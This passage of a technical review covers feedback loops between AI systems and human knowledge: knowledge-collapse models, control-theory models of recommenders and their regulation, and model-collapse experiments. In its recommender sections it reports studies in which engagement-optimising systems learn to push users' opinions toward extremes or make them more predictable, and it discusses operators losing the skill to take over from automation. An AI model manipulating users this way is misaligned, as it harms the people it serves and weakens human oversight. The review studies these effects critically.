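Better pooling raises welfare at every accuracy for which the high stock exists, because the same effort produces more general knowledge and the larger stock makes further effort worthwhile. If the elasticity-6 community doubled its pooling, it would collapse at an accuracy of about 0.39 instead of 0.25. But the returns diminish quickly. In very large communities, the accuracy at which collapse occurs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge.

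Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a regulator who can add random noise to the AI's advice. Under their two-phase policy, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people learn for themselves and the stock climbs past the tipping point, and then allows advice up to the accuracy that maximises long-run welfare. The first phase is unnecessary if the stock is already high enough, and the second needs no cap if the AI is less accurate than the welfare-maximising level anyway. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, omits these conditions and says that a two-phase policy is necessary in general.

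The proof that this policy is optimal uses average welfare over an infinite future, which no finite period can affect. Welfare lost during a moratorium would therefore not count, even if the moratorium lasted a century. A moratorium also fails if the stock has already fallen below the level from which people could recover without AI.

The cap would be hard to set safely. For elasticities above 4, the best accuracy in the limit of a very large community is more than 80% of the accuracy that destroys the high stock. A regulator who overshot the best value by a quarter would therefore cause the collapse the cap was meant to prevent. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that the cap is feasible, because no developer wants to make its product worse and a global limit would require countries to verify one another's models. They think individual professions could restrict AI advice, as some already restrict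 human advice, but they prefer to strengthen universities, open repositories and professional bodies. Strengthening these institutions seems the better choice, since pooling knowledge helps whether or not the elasticity is high.

### An archive that people and AI both write

A fuller loop would let the AI get worse as the knowledge it learns from deteriorates. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, build such a model around a shared archive, such as Wikipedia or a body of public code. It has five variables: the archive's size, K, its average quality, q, the skill of the AI model, human skill, H, and the volume of questions that people put to the AI, Q. The size changes by the rule

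change in K = h·H + m·Q·p − d·K

The first term is what people write, and the second is what the AI writes. Moderators admit a share p of the AI's answers, and p depends on how accurate those answers are. A fraction d of the archive becomes obsolete in each period. Accuracy is the archive's quality multiplied by a factor that rises with the model's skill.

A damaging loop starts when human skill falls. In the baseline settings, a 10-point drop on a 100-point scale raises the rate of new questions by about 65%. More of the AI's answers then enter the archive and pull its quality down towards their own. A poorer archive teaches people less and makes the AI that tutors them less accurate, so human skill falls again. The next model also trains on this poorer archive.

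The moderators provide a corrective loop. In the baseline, they admit half of the AI's answers when accuracy is 0.5, but only 27% when it is 0.4. As the archive deteriorates and accuracy falls, less AI text gets in and human writing counts for more. The loop works only if moderators notice the drop in accuracy. With the most lenient moderation that Nettasinghe and Zhao simulate, the same drop reduces admissions only from 50% to 47.5%.

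Their simulations produce these regimes, among others.

| Regime | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy growth | People write at a higher rate than the AI and learn mainly from the archive | The archive and human skill grow, with slightly lower quality than without AI |
| Inverted flow | The AI writes at the higher rate | Quality and model skill fall, and human skill stalls |
| Inverted learning | People learn more from the AI than from the archive | Human skill levels off too low, followed by quality and model skill |
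| Collapse | Both inversions | Human skill, model skill and quality all decline while questions surge |
| Oscillation | The AI writes at the higher rate, moderation is lenient and questions rise steeply when skill drops | Surges of questions and swings in quality repeat |

In another run, the AI learned much faster from its users' feedback. Its skill kept rising while the archive deteriorated, so a developer who watched only the model would have seen nothing wrong.

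Some of these results follow almost directly from the assumptions. In all nine published simulations, the AI's accuracy can't exceed 73% of the archive's quality, so whatever it writes lowers the average. The simulations therefore exclude an AI that writes better than the typical contributor. Strict moderation succeeds largely by keeping AI text out. In a case study meant to resemble medical research, the settings admit less than 3% of the AI's answers.

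Nettasinghe and Zhao also report that stricter moderation prevents collapse even when both inversions are present. But in the run that shows this, people also write five times as fast as in the collapse run, and the AI writes three-fifths as fast. The extra human writing may therefore have done as much to prevent collapse as the stricter moderation. Producing the oscillations required even more parameter changes, including setting task difficulty to a thousand times its baseline value.

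Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted the size equation to English Wikipedia for the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. For each month they counted new pages, editors who made at least five edits (a measure of human skill), and page views in millions (a stand-in for questions to AI).

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing rate, h | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| AI writing rate, m | almost 0 | 0.96 |
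| Typical error, new pages per month | 1,814 | 867 |

Nettasinghe and Zhao interpret the change as a partial shift from human to AI writing. The later AI rate stayed between about 0.8 and 1.1 when they changed the time lag, the moderation and other settings. The two rates multiply different quantities, so they are not shares of the new pages, and people may still write most new pages. They call the fit a proof of concept and not a causal test. The fit does not test the equations for quality, model skill, human skill or questions.

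The page views are a bigger problem because they count people reading Wikipedia, and the fit includes no data on AI use or AI-written text. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people read Wikipedia less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute, in which case page views would fall as people asked the AI more questions. The coefficient m could also reflect any source of new pages that tracks readership more closely than it tracks the number of active editors. Testing whether AI is replacing human writing on Wikipedia would require estimating how many of the new pages an AI wrote.

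## Control-theory models of recommender systems and their regulation

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles each user sees. It usually works towards a goal, unlike the AI in Nettasinghe and Zhao's archive, which adds text without one. In control theory, a controller acts on a controlled system, measures the result, and uses the measurement to choose the next action that serves its objective. In control models of social media, the recommender is the controller, users' opinions are the controlled system, clicks are the measurement, and the objective is engagement, meaning how much people click, watch or comment.

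Unlike a thermostat, which has a set point for temperature, a recommender with an engagement objective has no set point for users' opinions, so those opinions can move a long way without the controller registering any error.

### When a correction comes late

Platforms and regulators often learn about a problem some time after it starts, and a correction of the right size can then do harm. Suppose a platform wants to keep the share of angry posts in its feed at some target, and let x be the deviation from that target. In each round it removes a fraction k of the deviation it has measured. With up-to-date measurements, k = 1 removes the deviation in one step, and any k between 0 and 2 removes it eventually. If the measurements are one round old, the deviation follows the rule

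x(next) = x − k·x(previous)

If k = 1 again and some event raises x from 0 to 1, the deviations are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on forever, because each correction comes one round too late. Longer delays require gentler corrections. With this delay the deviation dies out only if k is below 1, and with a delay of two rounds only if k is below about 0.62.

Delay is less of a problem for the simple retraining loop, x(next) = s + g·x. Deviations in this loop fade by themselves whenever g is between −1 and 1, so the loop still settles if the old output takes several rounds to come back, only more slowly. The recommender models below all assume that the controller gets its measurements immediately, so they leave out instability caused by delay.

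### One reader and one news site

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled the smallest such loop. A single reader has an opinion on one issue, such as immigration, between −1 (against) and 1 (in favour). Each article is worth either 1 or −1. After each article, the opinion changes by the rule

opinion(next) = α·prejudice + β·opinion + γ·article

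The prejudice is the reader's initial opinion, which permanently influences their later opinions. The weights α, β and γ add up to one. A headline moves the reader's opinion whether or not the reader clicks on it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer material one already agrees with, affects only the clicks. The chance of a click is (1 + opinion)/2 for an article in favour and (1 − opinion)/2 for one against, so a reader with an opinion of 0.3 clicks on 65% of the articles in favour and 35% of those against.

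The site begins with one article of each kind in random order. After that, 95% of the time it shows the kind with the reader's higher click rate, breaking ties at random. The other 5% of the time it shows the other kind, in case that would do better.

In the simulations, the reader usually ends up being shown one kind of content consistently. The table gives the long-run averages, calculated from the published formulas, for a reader with a prejudice of 0.3 and weights of 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15.

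| What the site shows | Reader's average opinion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally, at random | 0.15 | 50% |
| Mostly articles in favour | 0.60 | 77% |
| Mostly articles against | −0.30 | 63.5% |

A reader who starts out mildly in favour can therefore end up strongly in favour or mildly against, and either state sustains itself. In the last row, the reader clicks about 65% of the articles against and 35% of those in favour. The site's records correctly show a preference for articles against, but the site's choices produced that preference.

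Chance decides between the two outcomes, mostly in the early rounds. In this example, there is a 13% chance that the reader clicks the first article against and not the first one in favour, which gives an early lead to the side the reader leans away from. Such a lead can be reversed, as in one published simulation that starts with mostly negative articles and later switches to positive ones. But switches should become rarer, because the site never discards old clicks. After 100 rounds it has shown the less favoured kind only about five times, so a few clicks can reverse the comparison. After 1,000 rounds it has shown that kind about 50 times, so a few clicks have less effect.

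If a reader's prejudice is strong enough, chance no longer decides the outcome. With the weights above, both outcomes are possible for any prejudice between −0.9 and 0.9. If prejudice counts for twice as much as each article, the range shrinks to between −0.45 and 0.45, and readers outside it get mostly articles from their own side.

The site could limit its influence by choosing at random more often, but it would lose clicks. For a reader with no prejudice, the extra clicks from personalisation are proportional to the square of the distortion in the reader's opinion. Halving the distortion therefore loses three-quarters of the extra clicks, a large loss for a company that sells advertising.

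### A network of users

Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, added other people to the loop. They used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which extends DeGroot's averaging model by letting people stay partly attached to their initial opinions. With opinions between 0 and 1, user i's opinion changes by the rule

x_i(next) = (1 − λ_i)·(Σ_j w_ij·x_j + b_i·u) + λ_i·x_i(0)

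Here x_j is user j's current opinion and w_ij is the weight that user i gives it. The recommender shows a position u, and user i gives it weight b_i. For each user, these weights add up to one. The last term contains the user's initial opinion, x_i(0), and λ_i measures stubbornness. A user with λ_i = 1 never changes opinion, and one with λ_i = 0 is not attached to the initial opinion.

The recommender acts like one more acquaintance, except that it shows everyone the same position. Engagement falls with the squared distance between that position and each user's opinion. Sprenger and colleagues compared two recommenders. A simple one always shows the average of current opinions, which maximises engagement at that moment. A planner uses the whole equation to calculate the best sequence for the next 50 rounds, applies the first step and then repeats the calculation.

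In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, the recommender that planned ahead always did slightly better than the simple one. In the networks with the fewest connections, the average user ended up 0.5% away from the opinion they would have reached without a recommender. The most affected user ended up 92.5% away with the planner and 91.6% away with the simple recommender. The average effect can therefore be small even when the effect on a few people is very large, whether or not the recommender plans ahead.

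Neither recommender leaves any user with an opinion outside the group's initial range. Rossi's site can push a reader further out because it offers only the two most extreme positions.

### Why changing users can pay

Planning made a larger difference in a network with one radical user, whose opinion was 0 and never moved. The other five started between 0.59 and 0.83, were hardly stubborn, and paid no attention to him. All six users saw the same content, so nothing could suit them all. Sprenger and colleagues gave the planner no aim except engagement, and it showed content close to the radical's view. This drew the other users towards that view, until a single position suited the group better. The planner's final engagement cost was 57% lower than the simple recommender's, and it shifted opinions by 24.9% more on average.

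Rossi's model of a reader shows a simpler version of the same incentive. A reader with an opinion of 0 will click half the articles whatever the site shows, while a reader with an opinion of 1 will click every article in favour. The committed reader is easier to predict and brings in more clicks. If a system's reward counts only the next click, the system gains nothing by changing the reader, although it may do so anyway. If the reward is the total number of clicks over months, a policy that makes readers more predictable scores higher, and training can find that policy without anyone intending it.

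Krueger, Maharaj and Leike named this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In toy simulations, they found that changing only the training method could bring out a system's incentive to exploit its influence on its own inputs. Adding meta-learning, an outer round of training that adjusts how a system learns, was sometimes enough to do this.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues proposed that, before releasing a recommender, developers predict how it would change people's preferences and penalise changes that strayed too far from those considered safe, such as the changes that would have happened without it. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way still produced engagement. This would be hardest for a dominant system, because few people would remain outside its influence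 to show how preferences develop without it.

### When the best policy is unstable

A designer might try to solve the problem by rewarding engagement and penalising extreme opinions at the same time. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, worked out how strong the penalties must be. Their model covers many users and several related topics, but one user and one topic are enough to show the reasoning. Let x be the user's opinion, with 0 as both the neutral position and the opinion the user would hold without the recommender. The recommender chooses a position u so as to keep this cost low over time:

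cost = (p + d)·x² + c·u² − e·x·u

The weight e rewards agreement with the user, which stands for engagement. The weight p penalises extreme opinions, d penalises departures from what the user would otherwise think, and c penalises strong recommendations. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation at that moment is u = e·x/(2c), which leaves a cost of

(p + d − e²/(4c))·x²

If the bracket is positive, extreme opinions worsen the recommender's score and the optimal policy keeps opinions stable. If it is negative, the score improves as the user becomes more extreme. The design problem is therefore well posed if p + d is greater than e²/(4c), so doubling the reward for engagement quadruples the total penalty on opinions required. For a whole network, Mariano and Frasca prove that it is sufficient for the same condition to hold with the largest engagement reward and the smallest penalties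 of any user. This is stricter than necessary, because the largest reward and the smallest penalties may belong to different users.

In one of Mariano and Frasca's examples, which lies exactly on the boundary, the recommender minimizes (u − η·x)², where u is the recommendation and x is the user's opinion. It does this perfectly by showing each user an opinion η times as strong as their own. If the topics don't affect one another and η is above 2, opinions then grow without limit while the quantity being minimized stays at zero. The recommender causes this growth, and opinions would return to neutral if it showed only neutral content. Mariano and Frasca say the optimal input is zero and fails to counteract the growth, but by "input" they mean the recommendation minus η·x.

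In another example, a policy scores better the more slowly it returns opinions to neutral. Scores approach a limit that no policy reaches, so no policy is best. According to the published equations, this limit exists only if opinions must eventually return to neutral. If they can end up anywhere, the recommender can improve its score without limit by letting them grow more extreme.

*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) extended the analysis to users' inner beliefs, which add a constant term to the equations. The optimal policy may then need a constant correction. This correction doesn't always exist, and when it does, it can leave opinions as unstable as before.

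They also added a penalty for showing people positions far from their own. This penalty is less protective than it sounds, because a recommender can avoid it entirely by showing users exactly what they already think. With one user, the problem is ill posed whenever e is greater than p + d + c, however large the new penalty is.

If the condition holds, a stabilising policy exists, but choosing one user's content may require knowing everyone's opinions. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) presents stable policies that use only part of this information but perform somewhat worse. All three papers allow opinions and recommendations to take any value. On a real platform, "unstable" would mean that opinions moved towards the most extreme content available.

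### Regulating the loop from outside

A regulator can't usually choose a platform's cost function, but it can set requirements for the results. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) takes two such requirements from civil-rights law. Equal treatment requires that everyone get the same information and the same result in a single pass through the loop. Equal impact requires that each person's average result over many rounds settle at a value that is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on where that person started.

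Treating people equally can lead to unequal outcomes. Suppose a lender offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted. This treats people equally, but those with low incomes default more often and then lose access to credit. A limit of three times each person's salary treats people differently, but it may let more of them repay and build a good record.

Equal impact requires ergodicity, which means that a system's long-run averages are the same from every starting point. The police urn with equal crime rates isn't ergodic, because the long-run share of patrols depends on the first few draws. For systems with a limited set of states, the condition Zhou and colleagues give is roughly that people can eventually get from any state to any other and that the system doesn't run through its states in a fixed cycle. A rule that denied credit for life after one default would break this condition.

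A regulator's own methods can also destroy ergodicity. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this can happen with integral control, in which a controller adds up past errors and keeps adjusting until the overall result is on target. Suppose a lender must approve 100 of 200 equally reliable applicants each year, and adjusts its cut-off score to meet that number. If repaying a loan raises a person's score, the same 100 people may qualify every year. The lender meets its target, but each person's chance of getting a loan then depends on whether they were approved in the first year.

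Zhou and colleagues illustrate equal impact by simulating 1,000 American households that apply for mortgages from 2002 to 2020. The lender approves everyone for two years and then builds a new scoring rule each year from income and past defaults. Average default rates for Black, white and Asian households fall to a similar level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the simulation draws each household a new income every year. No household stays poor for long, so the design itself removes much of the effect of a household's starting income. Default rates also cover only households that got a mortgage. Under the paper's example scoring rule, households earning $15,000 or less never get one, so default rates can be similar even when access to mortgages is very unequal.

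European law addresses feedback loops more narrowly. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops. The European Commission's original proposal, which Zhou and colleagues quote, required only appropriate measures against the loops.

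These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Ordinary news and video feeds are not on the list. The Act's article on these duties also sets no test of stability or long-run impact, and it may be hard to say whether a model "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it privately and releases the result as a new version.

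### Losing the ability to intervene

Regulation also depends on people remaining able to intervene. Basir (2026) argues in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* that serious harm often comes from repeating actions that are each reasonable and within the rules, while reliance grows and oversight weakens. Basir tracks this build-up with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens sit in places and each event adds, removes or moves some of them. The main worked example is traffic management.

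To illustrate such a model, suppose an AI runs a city's traffic signals, and the operators start with ten tokens that represent practice in running the signals by hand. They lose one token each month without practice, and they need three to take over in an emergency. Leaving the AI in charge is sensible every month, but after eight months the operators have too few tokens to take over. A penalty on lost skill would make this outcome less likely, whereas Basir's approach is to rule it out, for instance by blocking further automatic operation at three tokens until the operators complete a drill that restores some.

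Basir also claims that a system that runs long enough will eventually reach any unacceptable state that is reachable, but it may well never do so if the chance of reaching that state falls quickly enough from year to year. The paper is right that a model has to track accumulated reliance, but an ordinary model can do that too by including the amount of reliance in its description of the present. It is harder to measure how much skill the operators have left, and changing the diagram doesn't provide that measurement.

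### What the models assume about opinion

The recommender models represent each opinion as a number and update it by weighted averaging or a similar rule. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, write that extensive empirical studies support the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The work they cite includes research on how people in small groups influence one another, but it doesn't establish that a feed influences people the way an acquaintance would.

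Rossi and colleagues tried 116 combinations of weights, and Sprenger and colleagues generated their networks at random, but neither team estimated its weights from real users. Mariano and Frasca assume that the recommender has access to everyone's opinions and to how people influence one another, but acknowledge that a platform would have to estimate these from sparse and noisy data. Sprenger and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to determine the exact dynamics of most networks.

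The results also depend on the set-up. Davidson and Ye simulated many users, who could like, dislike or ignore content and watch it for longer or shorter times. A population that started out neutral became polarised fairly easily, but the recommender didn't make an already polarised population more polarised. When there were only a few kinds of content, adding neutral content reduced polarisation, and so did promoting posts that were popular with everyone. Rossi's results are extreme partly because the site has no neutral articles.

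Where opinions end up depends less on the size of a headline's effect than on the ratio of γ to α, the pull of new articles relative to the pull of old beliefs. With the weights in the table, a single unread headline moves a neutral reader by 7.5% of the whole scale, which is hard to believe. If α and γ were both a hundred times smaller, each row would still have the same average opinion, but the reader would take more than a hundred times as long to reach it. The site would also have more time to learn the reader's original leaning, so the odds of the two outcomes would change. A short persuasion experiment can measure γ, but measuring α requires following people long after the articles stop.

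## Experiments that train models on their own output

Researchers can run an entire feedback loop if it contains only models, which they can't do with a population of readers. They train a model on real data, use it to generate a new dataset, train the next model on that dataset, and repeat. They can change one step and run the loop again to see what difference it makes. These experiments led to the idea of model collapse and to a dispute about whether it would happen outside the laboratory.

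### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest case is a bell curve, which has only two settings, a mean and a variance (the square of the standard deviation, which measures width). The experimenter draws 100 random samples from a curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, fits a new curve to them, and repeats both steps with each new curve.

A sample's own mean lies in its middle, so the data points are on average slightly closer to it than to the true mean. The variance measured around it is therefore a little too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/n for n samples. After t rounds,

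expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples a round, the expected variance falls by 1% each time, to about 37% after 100 rounds.

Statisticians often correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance at 1, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still tends to zero with probability one. Random error typically raises or lowers the variance by about 14% in each round, and these errors multiply, so a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, the variance in a typical run is down to about 36%, while a few runs with very wide curves keep the average variance across runs at 1. The mean also drifts, typically by about one original standard deviation over the same 100 rounds.

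All of this drift comes from finite sampling. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected variance under the uncorrected formula would take 10,000 rounds to fall to 37% of its starting value. With unlimited samples it wouldn't change at all, as in Hardt's ideal case. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the standard deviation reaches zero after a number of rounds roughly equal to the number of samples per round, and concluded that forgetting is slow when samples are plentiful.

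Even a large dataset contains few examples of rare content. If a word occurs once in a corpus and the next corpus is a random sample of the same size, drawn from the first with replacement, the word has a 37% chance of vanishing, and it can't come back. A word that occurs five times has a 0.7% chance of vanishing. Suresh and colleagues found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the word's original count.

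Shumailov and colleagues also list two sources of error that more data does not remove: models that are too simple for their data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and imperfect training methods.

### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on these continuations.

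They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later rounds contained no real articles, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means perplexity rose to between 54 and 62. The loss was large, but these models still predicted Wikipedia better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. The loss was minor in runs that kept a random 10% of the original data each round and trained for longer.

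The text got much worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model produced text about revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether repetition caused the decline, the team penalised it, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

The experiment probably exaggerated the effect by generating text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it drops unusual wording even if the model has learned it perfectly. The narrowing therefore came partly from how the models generated text, not only from finite sampling.

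Alemohammad and colleagues ran similar loops with image models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). They compared training on synthetic data alone, on synthetic data plus a fixed real dataset, and on synthetic data plus new real data each round. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) reports that only the loop with new real data avoided deterioration.

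### Replacing or keeping the old data

Old text stays on the web when new text is added. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues noted that most earlier experiments had replaced the data each round, and tested what happens when it accumulates. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the new model generated a dataset of the same size, which the team either substituted for the old data or added to it.

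When each round's synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, the models' error on real test stories rose each round, but when the new stories were added to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. Under replacement, the models deteriorated faster when the team made the models' writing less random, which fits the concern about beam search. Because accumulating stories also gives later models more data, the team tested whether quantity alone explained the difference by replacing the old stories with a larger synthetic set each round. Error still rose, though more slowly.

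A simple model shows why. Suppose each round fits a straight line to data generated from the previous fit plus fresh random noise. If each round's data replaces the last, each round's noise carries over in full, and the squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first fit. If the data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the pool when it is added, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error, relative to the first fit's, is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first fit's.

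| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data worked less well for images. With 200,000 photographs of faces, models trained on replaced data eventually produced only a single face. Accumulation preserved the main variations, such as gender, but error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even though its training data accumulated.

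The result for language also has two limits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data contained none of the rare human writing that people fear losing. And a model succeeded if it stayed close to the original data. In a changing society, such a model would become outdated, which is the drawback of old data that Hardt's equations also show.

### The share of fresh data

A loop can also mix in new real data at a constant rate. Bertrand and colleagues (2023) studied when a loop with a fixed mixture stays near a good model. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) states that guaranteeing this requires the first model to be accurate enough and the share of clean data to stay high.

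*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) describes how the outcome depends on the share of fresh data in diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. If a fraction α of each training set is fresh, an error made m rounds ago counts (1 − α)^(2m) times as much as a new one. After ten rounds, an error counts 12% as much with 10% fresh data and about a millionth as much with 50%. If every round adds the same small error, the total levels off at roughly 5.3 times one round's error with 10% fresh data, 1.3 times with 50%, and 1.01 times with 90%, apart from constants that the theorem leaves open. In a 20-round test on artificial data, the output lost its shape at 10%, spread moderately at 50% and held steady at 90%.

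Even flawless training can leave a permanent error in a diffusion model. The last steps of noise removal are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early, which leaves a faint blur. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, proved that if every round includes some fresh data and the blur is the only error, the loop converges to a single distribution, a mixture of copies of the real data blurred once, twice, three times and so on. On average, the output has been blurred 1/α times, where α is the fraction of fresh data in each round, or ten times with 10% fresh data.

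Each feature of the data follows the one-line loop. If one pass preserves a fraction r of a feature, then

feature(next) = r·(α·true value + (1 − α)·feature)

and it settles at αr/(1 − (1 − α)r) of its true value. Suppose one pass preserves 99% of a coarse feature and 90% of a fine one. With half the data fresh, the loop ends up with 98% of the coarse feature and 82% of the fine one. With a tenth fresh, it keeps 91% and 47%. This is a stable fixed point at a bad value, and a small blur that no one would notice in a single round becomes a large loss of detail. Khelifa and colleagues also proved that developers could prevent the build-up by stopping later and later in successive rounds, so that the blur shrinks towards zero.

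### Collapse before the scores fall

If rare content disappears first, average scores may not reveal the loss. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) looks for earlier warning signs, chiefly a fall in entropy. Entropy here is the model's average uncertainty about the next token on a fixed set of prompts. When it is low, the model puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations.

Zhang ran five loops on TinyStories in which the synthetic share rose from zero to 100% over four rounds. Entropy fell below half its starting value in round 4 in the median run, and perplexity rose above five times its lowest value in round 6 and stayed there. Zhang describes this as a two-round warning, but he compares a halving with a fivefold rise, so the length of the warning depends partly on the thresholds he chose.

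He repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on wikitext2. The table shows entropy and then perplexity for three loops. One moved to fully synthetic data, another mixed in 10% real text, and the third reduced the synthetic share when entropy fell.

| Round | Fully synthetic | 10% real text | Share adjusted by feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 |
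| 2 | 2.64, 23.0 | 1.69, 32.9 | 2.80, 23.4 |
| 4 | 1.25, 50.1 | 1.79, 33.8 | 2.51, 21.5 |
| 10 | 0.78, 208.0 | 2.21, 29.7 | 2.46, 21.0 |

For two rounds, perplexity improved in the loop moving toward fully synthetic data while entropy fell, so a developer who watched only perplexity would have seen progress. But a model that is learning well also becomes more certain, and entropy fell almost as much in the feedback loop, which stayed healthy. In the loop with 10% real text, entropy dropped below half its starting value by round 2. Under Zhang's rule, that marks the start of collapse, yet the model recovered. In the fully synthetic loop, perplexity had already doubled from its low point by the time entropy crossed that line. Entropy may still be worth watching, but these runs don't show that it reliably warns of collapse.

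Early detection would be valuable because late repairs take more real text and more training. Zhang took models from four stages of one TinyStories run and trained them briefly on data with 0.5% real text. Perplexity fell to 57 for the round-4 model but only to 124 for the round-8 model. With 10% real text and four times as much training, all four models recovered to between 37 and 41.

Counts of rare items can mislead in a similar way. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) describes a model that was repeatedly retrained on small pictures of clothing, some of them deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The distortion had led the classifier to label other garments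 as bags and had made the actual bags less typical.

### What each side means by collapse

Much of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit. They point out that others use the word for convergence on one or a few outputs, for output that becomes uniform, or for the amplification of a model's quirks. Shumailov and colleagues say early collapse begins when a model loses information about rare content. By that definition, the face generator whose faces lost their glasses had begun to collapse, although according to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulating data had slowed the collapse.

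*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) applies Alemohammad and colleagues' term "MAD" (Model Autophagy Disorder) to any loop whose expected distance from the real data keeps increasing. In the straight-line model, accumulating data increases the error every round but never beyond 1.64 times its initial value, so the loop stays MAD without ever collapsing in Gerstgrasser's sense. With less and less fresh data, the diffusion models' limit approaches pure noise, which is meaningless but varied, so their output doesn't narrow.

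The teams largely agree that replacing all real data causes serious damage, and that keeping or adding enough of it limits the damage. They disagree about which set-up resembles the real world. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) for the view that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic training. For a society, unlimited error is probably the least useful definition of collapse, because a developer would notice gibberish and go back to an earlier model. Slow loss of rare content is harder to notice, and it can happen even when average error stays bounded.

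### When people choose what to keep

People publish the chatbot answers they like and discard others, so the next training set reflects their choices as well as the model's output. Ferbach and colleagues, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved that such a loop moves towards what the choosers prefer. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, add that this requires reliable curation.

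A small calculation shows how this reduces variety. Suppose a model writes two kinds of story, A and B, equally often. In each round people see random pairs and keep one story from each. Sixty per cent of them always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. If p is the share of A, then

p(next) = p + 0.2·p·(1 − p)

The share of A passes 90% after 11 rounds and continues towards 100%. Users are still divided 60 to 40, but the model has almost stopped writing what the minority wants. Larger datasets don't help, because the loss comes from selection rather than sampling error. Even the raters in Juzek and Ward's experiment, who chose abstracts with more of the favoured words only 52.4% of the time, would take a model from 50% to 90% in about 46 rounds.

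New human writing limits the effect. If people wrote a tenth of each training set, with A and B in the proportion 60 to 40, A would settle at 84%. If they wrote half, A would settle at 65%, close to what people want. A developer could also avoid the problem by giving each user the kind they prefer, which isn't possible with a single shared ranking of outputs.

### Which remedies work

Every remedy with good results adds a signal from outside the loop. Fresh data supplies a new one, and accumulation keeps the signal in earlier data. In Zhang's GPT-2 runs, perplexity after ten rounds was 29.7 when 10% of the training text was real and 208.0 when all of it was synthetic.

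Zhang's feedback method works like a thermostat, lowering the synthetic share of the data as entropy falls. It did even better on GPT-2, but apparently because it used far more real text, which made up about half the data in later rounds. He tested this explanation on TinyStories, averaging the results over five runs.

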